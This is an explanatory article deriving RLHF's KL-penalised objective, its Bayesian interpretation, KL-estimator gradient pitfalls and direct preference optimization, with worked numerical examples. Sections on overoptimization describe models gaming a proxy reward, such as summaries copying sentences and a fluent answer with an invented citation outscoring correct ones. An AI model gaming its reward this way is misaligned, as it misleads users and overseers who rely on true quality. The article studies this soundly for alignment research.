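# Alignment training methods derived by mathematical analysis of the training objective

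## The penalised reward objective and its exact solution

Alignment training methods adjust an AI model after its initial training so that it behaves as its designers and users want. Many of them come from trial and error. For a smaller group, researchers wrote down the quantity that training maximises, solved for the exact maximum or proved a bound on how badly training could go wrong, and derived a method from the result.

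A method belongs to this group if mathematical analysis either produced it or changed it. Analysis produced direct preference optimization (DPO), which replaces a reinforcement-learning procedure with a simple loss on pairs of responses. The main example of the second kind is the KL penalty, which penalises a model for drifting from the model that training started with. Practitioners were already using it successfully before analysis explained it and so changed it. A method that analysis only explained does not qualify. The group also includes identity preference optimization, chi-squared penalties, quantilization and the methods built on best-of-n sampling. Most methods in the group start from the same objective, whose exact solution can be written in one line.

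### Policies, reward models and human feedback

A language model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. When treated as a rule for choosing responses, the model is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Given a question about the capital of Australia, a policy might assign 0.9 to "Canberra", 0.05 to "Sydney" and the remaining 0.05 to all other responses. The *reference policy* is the fixed model that training starts from, and engineers measure how far the trained policy moves away from it. It is usually a pretrained model that has also had some supervised training on examples of good responses.

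Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. In the first, people compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons because people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Engineers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number.

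Something has to connect the numbers to the choices, and that is the job of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. Write r(y) for the score of response y. The assumption is

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))).

The log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores. If one summary scores 2 and another scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks the first is 73%. A gap of three points raises it to 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still treats Bradley-Terry as the standard model of preference labels.

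The formula depends only on differences in score, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt does not change its predictions. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, and Ziegler's team rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the reference policy.

In the second stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The usual choice has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and changes the policy in small steps.

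### Overoptimization

The reward model's score is a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality that the designers care about, which nobody can observe directly. Ziegler and colleagues found a gap between the two when they trained a model to summarise. They told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but gave no instruction about copying. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, yet labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written references in 96% of cases on Reddit and 84% on news. The team attributed this preference to how easy copying is to check, which lets a labeler who mainly looks for it work fast.

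This mismatch can get worse with more training. In *overoptimization*, also called reward hacking, proxy reward goes up while true reward goes down. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) presents this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper uses a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to track both rewards cheaply. Aouad and colleagues define overoptimization a little more precisely as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true one.

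### The objective

The common defence is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference. This needs a measure of distance, and the standard one is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). Draw responses from the new policy, take for each the logarithm of its new probability divided by its reference probability, and average:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π is the policy, π₀ the reference policy, and the sum runs over all responses y. Suppose the reference policy gives some response one time in ten and the new policy gives it every time. The ratio is 10, and the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The divergence is zero only if the two policies are identical.

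Because the average is over the new policy's own responses, the measure treats dropping responses differently from adding them. The penalty is modest if the new policy drops some of the reference's responses, but it can be large if the policy adopts a response the reference almost never gives. It is infinite if the policy gives a response that has probability zero under the reference.

The objective of the second stage is then

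J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the expectation E is over responses drawn from π, and training averages the whole expression over prompts. The coefficient β (beta) works as an exchange rate. With β = 1, one nat of divergence costs one point of reward, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages varied output, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. In their style-writing tasks, it was also part of the task itself, because the labelers judged only style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward model is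 perfect.

Some papers set a limit on the KL divergence instead of penalising it. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, maximise expected proxy reward subject to a KL divergence of at most K. The two forms are closely related, because the optimal policy for a given β is also the best policy available when K equals that policy's divergence. Ziegler's team found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence.

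### The derivation

The objective has an exact maximum, and finding it takes only algebra and one inequality. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, spell out the proof, which goes as follows for a single prompt. (The policy can treat each prompt separately, so solving one solves them all.)

Start by writing both terms as sums over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

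Both sums carry the weight π(y), so they combine. Taking −β outside gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [ log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − r(y)/β ].

Now r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), and subtracting a logarithm is the same as dividing inside one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

This almost has the form of a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the quantity in square brackets is not a probability distribution, because its values over all responses do not sum to 1. Call their sum Z, and divide by it:

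Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),  τ(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The new object τ is a genuine distribution. It takes the reference policy, multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β), and rescales. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length overview, uses the name *tilted distribution* for it. Replacing the square bracket by Z τ(y) and separating out the constant leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ τ).

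The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions coincide (Gibbs' inequality). This follows from log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. So the objective cannot exceed β log Z, and only the policy π = τ reaches that value.

The proof allows π to be any probability distribution on the set of responses, which Rafailov and colleagues call "a general non-parametric policy class". A real language model is a network with a fixed number of adjustable weights, and Korbak and colleagues note that the tilted distribution may lie outside what any such network can represent. The last equation still applies, because it holds for every policy. A policy's objective value is lower than τ's by exactly β times the policy's divergence from τ, so the best policy that a given network can represent is the one with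 the smallest divergence. Training reaches the tilted distribution only if the network is flexible enough to represent τ and the optimiser is good enough to find it.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the unscaled weights are

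- A: 0.5 × exp(0) = 0.50
- B: 0.4 × exp(1) ≈ 1.09
- C: 0.1 × exp(3) ≈ 2.01

They add up to Z ≈ 3.60, and dividing each by Z gives probabilities of about 0.14, 0.30 and 0.56. Halving β to 0.5 doubles every exponent and changes the probabilities to about 0.01, 0.07 and 0.92.

The β = 1 solution scores higher than the obvious alternatives. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.7 and no penalty. Always answering C gives a reward of 3 and a penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.3, which also leaves about 0.7. The tilted distribution has an expected reward of 1.98 and a penalty of 0.70, which leaves 1.28. This equals log Z, as the derivation requires. Under this distribution, the reward minus the penalty, r(y) − β log(τ(y)/π₀(y)), is 1.28 for each of the three responses, so shifting a little probability from one to another does not improve the score.

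The same numbers can illustrate overoptimization. Suppose the scores of A and B are correct, but C is a fluent answer that relies on an invented citation, so the reward model gives it 3 while a careful reader would give it 0.

| β | A | B | C | KL from reference (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
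| 2 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 1.25 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.98 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 1.88 | 2.83 | 0.07 |

As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises very slightly and then collapses. Every row after the first is the exact optimum of its objective, so better optimisation would not help. Errors in the reward model carry over to the exact solution, and the penalty only limits how much they can affect the policy.

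### Why nobody can compute Z for language

With three responses, Z is a sum of three terms. For language, Z has far too many terms to add up one by one. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), and in their style tasks it wrote continuations of 24 tokens. A single passage therefore has roughly 7 × 10¹¹² possible continuations. Computing Z exactly would mean running the reward model on every one of them, then doing the same for each new prompt.

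Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy, so it can be estimated by sampling, but this works only when the optimal policy is close to the reference. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the true value of Z is about 43.8, and 92% of it comes from C. Ten draws from the reference policy miss C about a third of the time, and the estimate is then at most 7.4. In language, the responses that contribute most to Z can be far rarer than one in ten. Ziegler and colleagues let their policy for cheerful text reach a divergence of 10 nats from the reference, at which responses drawn from the policy are, in geometric mean, some 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

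The team did use the sampling estimate where it was computationally feasible. They tested a 124-million-parameter model with a known reward, a classifier's rating of how positive the text was. They drew many continuations from the reference policy, reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the best achievable reward, and compared that estimate with the reward PPO had achieved. After 2 million training continuations PPO was still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences the estimate required too much computation, so they had nothing to compare PPO against. The test is decent evidence that reinforcement learning can get near the exact solution, but only for a small model, a simple reward and modest drift.

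PPO does not require computing Z. Every term in the penalised reward r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) can be computed for a response the policy has just produced, and β log Z is constant, so it does not affect which direction improves the policy. Z also cancels when comparing two responses, because both have the same Z in the denominator, and DPO depends on this cancellation.

### Where the formula and the penalty came from

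The formula predates its use on language models. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) wanted to keep a learning agent from losing too much of what it had learned from past data. They maximised expected reward under a hard limit on the KL divergence between the new policy's behaviour and the observed data. The resulting policy is proportional to the observed distribution times an exponential, whose exponent includes both the reward and the value of the states that an action leads to. The state values matter for a robot but drop out when a whole response counts as one action. Their experiments were on small benchmark problems and simulated robot table tennis. The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty comes from a related tradition, control as inference, which treats choosing good actions as a problem of computing probabilities. Levine (2018) gives the general derivation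 in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*.

The penalty was first used to train sequence models in music and chemistry. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a network trained to continue melodies, rewarded it for obeying rules of music theory, and penalised its KL divergence from the original network to preserve what it had learned from real melodies. They did the same for strings of characters that encode drug-like molecules. They considered neither the data nor the hand-written reward a reliable guide on its own. Ziegler and colleagues, citing this work, applied the penalty to a pretrained language model with a reward learned from human comparisons, and later RLHF work adopted their set-up. Their paper already gives the tilted distribution as the optimal policy but uses it only as a benchmark for PPO, and training methods were derived from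 it later.

In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents have dropped the penalty, including those of GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi models. In one recipe for terminal agents that Lambert worked on, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version set β to zero. Many of these systems learn from rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer is correct, and Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. When β is zero, the tilted distribution is no longer the target of training, and the derivation does not determine where the policy ends up.

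## The KL penalty read as Bayesian inference

Ziegler and colleagues added the KL penalty to a reward objective as a safeguard. In 2022 Korbak and colleagues started from the tilted distribution, which is the exact solution to the same objective. They interpreted this distribution as a Bayesian posterior and concluded that training with the penalty approximates it. Their interpretation didn't change the loss function, but it gave practitioners an explanation of why the penalty works and a way to look for alternatives.

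### Why plain reward maximisation collapses the model

Without the penalty, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring response. Korbak's team call this *distribution collapse* and distinguish it from reward hacking and poor exploration. If users ask for a short poem about autumn and the reward model correctly identifies the best possible one, the optimal policy writes that same poem for all of them. More exploration would not help, because any probability on the second-best poem lowers the expected reward. Earlier studies had seen partial versions of this in trained models, which produced less fluent and more repetitive text in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

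The argument is weaker for tasks where people want only the best output, such as summarizing a document. Korbak's team concede this but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most probable output is often poor. The second reply is less convincing here because the most probable output need not be the one with the highest reward.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

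Bayesian inference multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood, which measures how well a hypothesis accounts for the evidence, and rescales the result. The tilted distribution has the same form:

τ(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The reference policy π₀ is the prior over responses. The evidence is the assumption that the response is good by the reward model's standard, and exp(r(y)/β) serves as the likelihood of that evidence given response y. In the earlier example with three responses, the prior odds of C against B were 1 to 4. C scores 2 higher than B, so with β = 1 the likelihood ratio is e² ≈ 7.4, and the posterior odds are about 1.85 to 1.

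This likelihood is a modelling choice. The Bradley-Terry model gives it some support at β = 1, where the likelihood ratio of two responses equals the odds that a person prefers one to the other. Halving β squares the ratio, as if two independent sources had given the same judgement. With a very small β, the reward model is therefore treated as far more informative than the comparisons it was trained on.

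The link to training comes from dividing the objective by β:

J(π)/β = E[r(y)/β] − KL(π ‖ π₀) = log Z − KL(π ‖ τ).

When a posterior is too hard to compute, statisticians often use *variational inference*, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the member closest to the posterior. The usual objective for that search is the middle expression, expected log-likelihood minus divergence from the prior. It is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds log Z. In the three-response example with β = 1, log Z is 1.28 and the untrained reference policy scores 0.70. The gap of 0.58 is that policy's KL divergence from the posterior. Penalised RLHF maximises this bound times β, so it is a form of variational inference, although it was in use before anyone described it that way.

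### Is reinforcement learning the wrong frame?

Korbak's team go further and argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They use a double dissociation, a form of argument from neuropsychology. The model degenerates if it is trained by reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation, but divergence minimisation works well on its own. They infer that the penalised objective succeeds because it minimises divergence.

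Experiments with the penalised objective cannot distinguish the two descriptions, because both give the same function of the policy and the same gradient, and so predict the same results. The first half of the dissociation also needs qualifying. Reasoning models trained without a penalty often become less varied, but they also get more problems right. The second half shows that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, but not that it is a bad description where engineers do use it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) takes the milder position that RLHF is a special case of matching a target distribution, and that techniques from reinforcement learning can make the general method less noisy.

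The 2022 paper also acknowledges that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing settings such as β, and that it does not yet explain why expected reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. A short calculation offers a partial explanation. If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the mean reward by σ²/β and gives a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is σ√(2 KL). This explains the observed pattern only if training passes close to the tilted distributions for successively smaller β, which the calculation does not establish.

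The Bayesian reading influenced later work on safety. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained model as a predictor of the world and hope to get safe outputs by conditioning it on suitable observations. They cite prompting and KL-penalised reinforcement learning as ways to condition it, but are unsure whether a model still behaves as a predictor after RLHF.

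### Separating the target from the approximation

The Bayesian view is most useful for separating two decisions in alignment training. Designers first choose a target distribution, then choose how to sample from it or train a model towards it. A bad result can come from the wrong target or from a poor approximation, and the two problems need different fixes.

The target distribution can also be defined without a reward model. To stop a chatbot from swearing, Korbak's team suggest assigning zero probability to every response that contains a curse and rescaling the rest. If a fifth of the reference policy's responses contain curses, each remaining response becomes 1.25 times as likely. The new distribution's KL divergence from the reference is only log 1.25 ≈ 0.22 nats, and the clean responses keep their relative frequencies.

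*Distribution matching* trains a policy towards such a target directly. Korbak's team point to generative distributional control, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2021. It minimises the *forward* KL divergence KL(τ ‖ π), an average over responses from the target. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises the *reverse* divergence KL(π ‖ τ), an average over responses from the policy. Since nobody can sample from the target directly, the simplest version of the method samples from the policy and reweights:

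1. Draw a batch of responses from the current policy.
2. Compute π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) for each, and use the batch to estimate Z.
3. Raise the log-probability of each response in proportion to τ(y)/π(y).

Korbak's team report results comparable with those of penalised reinforcement learning, but their method is noisy. If the target gives a response probability 0.56 and the policy gives it 0.001, that response almost never appears in a batch, and when it does it has a weight of 560. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) avoids such large weights by comparing the policy with the target only within each sampled group of responses, using squared error instead of forward KL.

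Both directions of KL belong to the family of *f-divergences*, which have the form Σ τ(y) f(π(y)/τ(y)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Go and colleagues extended distribution matching to this family in 2023. Differentiating gives one gradient for every member,

E[f′(π(y)/τ(y)) ∇ log π(y)],

with responses drawn from the policy. Changing f therefore changes only the weight on each sampled response. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with a subfamily that runs from reverse to forward KL. Members closer to forward KL gave more diverse outputs, at some cost in the share of outputs that were valid.

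Another option is to leave the model's weights unchanged and sample from the posterior when a user asks a question. Rejection sampling does this exactly if the maximum reward is known. It draws a response from the reference policy, accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), and otherwise tries again. In the three-response example with β = 1, this takes 5.6 draws on average. The average number of draws grows at least exponentially with the posterior's KL divergence from the reference, so a divergence of 10 nats requires at least e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 draws per accepted response. Korbak's team place simple output filters and several controlled-decoding methods in this family.

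Posterior samples can also serve as training data. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generates solutions to maths problems from the reference policy, keeps a correct one for each problem, and adds it to the solutions that the current policy learns from. Each kept solution is a draw from the reference policy conditioned on correctness, which is a posterior whose likelihood is 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones. ARMOR also trains a mixture of the current and reference policies. In a 7-billion-parameter model that had reached its peak, 200 further steps with ARMOR raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 15.2% to 18.1%. Adding the reference policy's solutions was enough to keep training stable, but the gains were largest when the mixture was used as well.

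Korbak's thesis applies the conditioning earlier, during pretraining. The model learns from internet text labelled with alignment scores, and its users then ask for text with a good score. Korbak found this more effective than using human feedback only during fine-tuning.

### Does the exact optimum keep its diversity?

Researchers often attribute lost diversity to the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL is *mode-seeking*. A policy that cannot represent the whole target minimizes reverse KL by covering one of the target's peaks well, since missing the others adds little to the divergence. Forward KL is *mode-covering*, because it becomes very large when the policy assigns very little probability to responses that are common under the target.

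That account covers divergence from a fixed target, but when the divergence is a penalty against the reference policy, its direction changes the target. The optimum is the tilted distribution under the usual reverse penalty and βπ₀(y)/(λ − r(y)) under a forward penalty KL(π₀ ‖ π), where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example, where C has the highest score, the two penalties give the following optima.

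| β | Reverse penalty: A, B, C | Forward penalty: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14, 0.30, 0.56 | 0.16, 0.19, 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.01, 0.07, 0.92 | 0.08, 0.10, 0.82 |
| 0.1 | under 10⁻¹², 8 × 10⁻⁹, almost 1 | 0.017, 0.020, 0.963 |

Neither penalty prevents concentration. At β = 1, the forward penalty puts more probability on C than the reverse penalty does. As β falls, the probabilities of the lower-scoring responses shrink exponentially under the reverse penalty but only in proportion to β under the forward one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general version of the forward-penalty result for a policy that chooses among solution strategies. The total probability of all strategies other than the best is at most β/Δ, where Δ is the gap in reward between the best strategy and the next.

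Under either penalty, however, two responses with the same reward keep the relative frequencies they had under the reference policy. If a checker gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, the exact optimum for a tiny β is close to the reference policy with its wrong answers removed. This optimum keeps every correct solution, but one that was rare under the reference policy stays rare compared with the others.

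A network may not be able to reach that optimum, because it cannot always predict at the start of a solution whether it will carry the method through correctly. Its only options may be a method that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 80%. With β = 0.001, the value Huang and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1, the reverse penalty multiplies the odds in favour of the better method by e¹⁰⁰. So even with a perfect checker, KL-regularised training can remove nearly all variety from the network's output at the optimum it can reach. GX-Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025).

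Experiments differ on whether forward or reverse KL works better. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a forward penalty preserved several styles of solution, while a reverse penalty left the model with one. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL did better on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more random than the task needed. The results are compatible if variety was the goal in the first experiment and accuracy was the goal in the second.

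### Estimating the penalty from samples

The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses, so training code estimates it from the responses it has sampled. Write ρ for π(y)/π₀(y), the policy's probability for a sampled response divided by the reference's. Engineers use three estimators, which they call k1, k2 and k3:

- k1 = log ρ
- k2 = ½(log ρ)²
- k3 = 1/ρ − 1 + log ρ

The averages of k1 and k3 both equal the KL divergence exactly. This holds for k3 because 1/ρ averages to 1 under the policy. The average of k2 is slightly wrong. k3 is also usually less noisy than k1 and never negative, so it looks like the best choice, and many programs put it in the loss and differentiate it automatically.

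Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that applying automatic differentiation to a sampled estimate of the KL divergence usually gives the wrong gradient. A change in the policy affects the KL divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response appears. Automatic differentiation of the sampled estimate captures only the change in the log-ratio.

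| Estimator in the loss | Average gradient | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | zero | adds noise and no penalty |
| k2 | gradient of KL(π ‖ π₀) | the intended penalty |
| k3 | gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π) | a forward KL penalty |

The k1 result follows because the gradient of log π(y), averaged over the policy's own responses, is zero. For k3, the whole effect comes from the term 1/ρ − 1, which is included only to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant leaves the average estimate unchanged but multiplies the strength of the penalty by that constant.

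Tang and Munos checked the consequences on a small problem with a computable optimum. With the k1 loss, the policy drifted away from the reference. With k3, it settled at the forward-penalty optimum βπ₀(y)/(λ − r(y)) rather than the tilted distribution. With correct gradients, it approached the tilted distribution, and came closer as the number of samples grew.

Their correction matters for the Bayesian reading of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, which samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest. GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so even a perfectly optimised run would miss the posterior. For text, most programs add a further error by computing the penalty separately for each token and ignoring how an early token changes the penalties on later ones. Tang and Munos found that the k3 loss for text does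 not follow the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

A correct alternative, used in early RLHF systems, is to subtract β log ρ from the reward and treat the result as a constant during the update. According to Huang and colleagues, reasoning recipes moved the penalty into the loss to avoid penalising long responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that k3 also gives a biased gradient when used in the reward, and that none of the configurations it considers is unbiased when the samples come from an older version of the policy. *expo* (2026) still puts k3 in the loss and describes it as unbiased, which is true of its value but not of its gradient.

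The error is small early in training or under a strong penalty, when the policy has not moved far, because forward and reverse KL are nearly equal for distributions that are close. Tang and Munos found that correct gradients made a significant difference when the divergence was large. For diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that training was stable with k2, but that with k1 the estimated divergence fell below zero and the gradients grew out of control. However, Huang and colleagues saw the same failures with k2 as with k3, so a faulty estimator cannot explain all the problems with the penalty.

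### How close training gets to the posterior

Other features of ordinary training also keep the policy from matching the posterior for the stated reference and β. Engineers often stop training early and keep the checkpoint with the best validation score. Clipping limits how far an update can move the policy from its own recent version, but it does not depend on the reference policy, so it does not determine which policy training should converge to.

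GRPO also divides each reward by the standard deviation within its group, which changes the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward. The effective β is the stated β times the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the responses are correct and about 0.1 when 99% are, so the penalty weakens as the model's accuracy on a prompt rises from 50% toward 100%.

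Resetting the reference policy has a larger effect. Suppose training reaches the posterior π₀ exp(r/β)/Z, the engineer makes this the new reference, and training continues to the new optimum. The result is proportional to π₀ exp(2r/β), the posterior for half the original β. After k resets, the effective coefficient is β/(k + 1). In Bayesian terms, each reset applies the same evidence again, and enough resets cause the collapse that the penalty is meant to prevent.

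Resets are nevertheless common and can help. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a changing reference as standard practice in policy-gradient methods. In the ARMOR experiments, resetting the reference every 80 to 160 steps gave higher accuracy than keeping it fixed. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) changes the reference with every batch, penalising divergence from the policy that generated the current one. Without this term, GRPO's error rose during training on tasks that give a reward only at the end. This kind of penalty limits the size of each step and has little to do with a prior. The Bayesian reading describes the penalised objective exactly, but only loosely describes many systems that use a KL term.

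### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

DAPO, an influential 2025 refinement of GRPO, has no KL term. *CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) attributes such removals to experience with long chains of reasoning, where a strict penalty kept models too close to the base model to develop new behaviour. The penalty also requires a second model in memory, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, was trained without it because the two models would not fit on the two H100 processors available. Practice in 2026 remains divided. *expo* keeps a KL penalty, as does *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model on agreement among its own answers.

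Li and colleagues measured what removal costs. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics with three algorithms, each with no penalty, with reverse KL at β = 0.04, and with a modified penalty of their own. Besides accuracy they measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Confidence here means the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common one. These are the GRPO results for the smaller model:

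| Training | MATH (four attempts) | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| No penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| Reverse KL | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| Modified penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |

Removing the penalty doubled the gain in mathematics but made the model less truthful and more overconfident. The other algorithms and the larger model showed the same pattern. The team's penalty measures divergence from a mixture of 80% current policy and 20% reference policy. That mixture always gives a response at least 0.8 times its probability under the current policy, so the divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 nats per token. The model can therefore adopt a token that was very unlikely under the reference policy and incur only a limited penalty.

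The table is stronger evidence for using some kind of penalty than for using this particular one, because Li and colleagues tested ordinary reverse KL at only one strength, 40 times the β of DeepSeek-R1. A weaker reverse KL penalty might have reached a similar compromise. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion through theory and experiment, finding that the penalty preserves diversity with some loss of training accuracy and helps only if the base model is already reasonably capable.

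Huang and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, β. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO until its validation accuracy peaked, made that checkpoint the reference, and continued training with different values of β. With no penalty, accuracy began to fall at once, although the training reward kept rising. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall, and a value of 1 prevented it by stopping nearly all improvement. Stronger penalties sharply reduced the reverse KL divergence from the reference, but the forward divergence fell much more slowly, which suggests that the policy was still dropping solutions the reference could produce. The policy overfit to the training problems even though the reward came from a reliable check of the final answer.

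*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty with a much worse reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was rewarded for confidence in its own programs, without running any tests. Four versions of this reward produced early gains followed by collapse. With one version, the average response shrank from about 7,350 tokens to under 650, and accuracy fell from a peak of 15.2% to 9.3% by step 200.

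A KL penalty with β = 0.005 had mixed effects. Under that same reward, accuracy with the penalty was still 13.0% at step 80, but the figure without it comes from step 200, so the comparison overstates the benefit. With the penalty, final accuracy was higher for two other versions (14.2% against 13.9%, and 14.1% against 13.3%) and lower for the fourth (12.7% against 13.9%). In those three cases the penalty mostly changed the form of the collapse, from responses that ran to the length limit to responses of little more than 1,000 tokens. The Bayesian reading does not strictly apply here because the reward depends on the policy's own confidence, so the likelihood changes as the policy does. GRPO with real test results and no KL penalty stayed stable and reached 15.4%.

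## Direct preference optimization: from the exact solution to a supervised loss

Penalised reinforcement learning moves a policy towards the tilted distribution by sampling responses and scoring them. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed that supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons can move a policy towards the same distribution. The exact solution gives the best policy for a known reward. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), inverts this solution to get the reward for which a known policy is best.

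### The derivation

Taking logarithms of the tilted distribution, τ(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(τ(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Nobody can compute β log Z for language, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Writing σ(u) for 1/(1 + exp(−u)) and substituting the reward gives

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( β log(τ(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β log(τ(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) ).

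The last step replaces the unknown τ with the policy in training, π, and chooses π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

L(π) = −average of log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ),

where the average runs over all recorded comparisons. Engineers fit reward models with the same loss. DPO only replaces the reward model's score with β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is called the *implicit reward*.

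The three-response example with β = 1 confirms the algebra:

| Response | Reference π₀ | Tilted τ | Implicit reward log(τ/π₀) | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.139 | −1.28 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.302 | −0.28 | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.559 | 1.72 | 3 |

Each implicit reward is lower than the original by log Z, which is 1.28, so the implicit rewards of C and A still differ by exactly 3. Both sets of rewards therefore predict that a person prefers C to A 95% of the time. Log Z also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry to rankings of several responses.

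### One reward from each class

Rafailov's team prove that every reward function is equivalent to one written as a log-ratio of two policies, provided that the reference policy gives every response some probability. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons and have the same optimal policy, so there is no need to distinguish them. Each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

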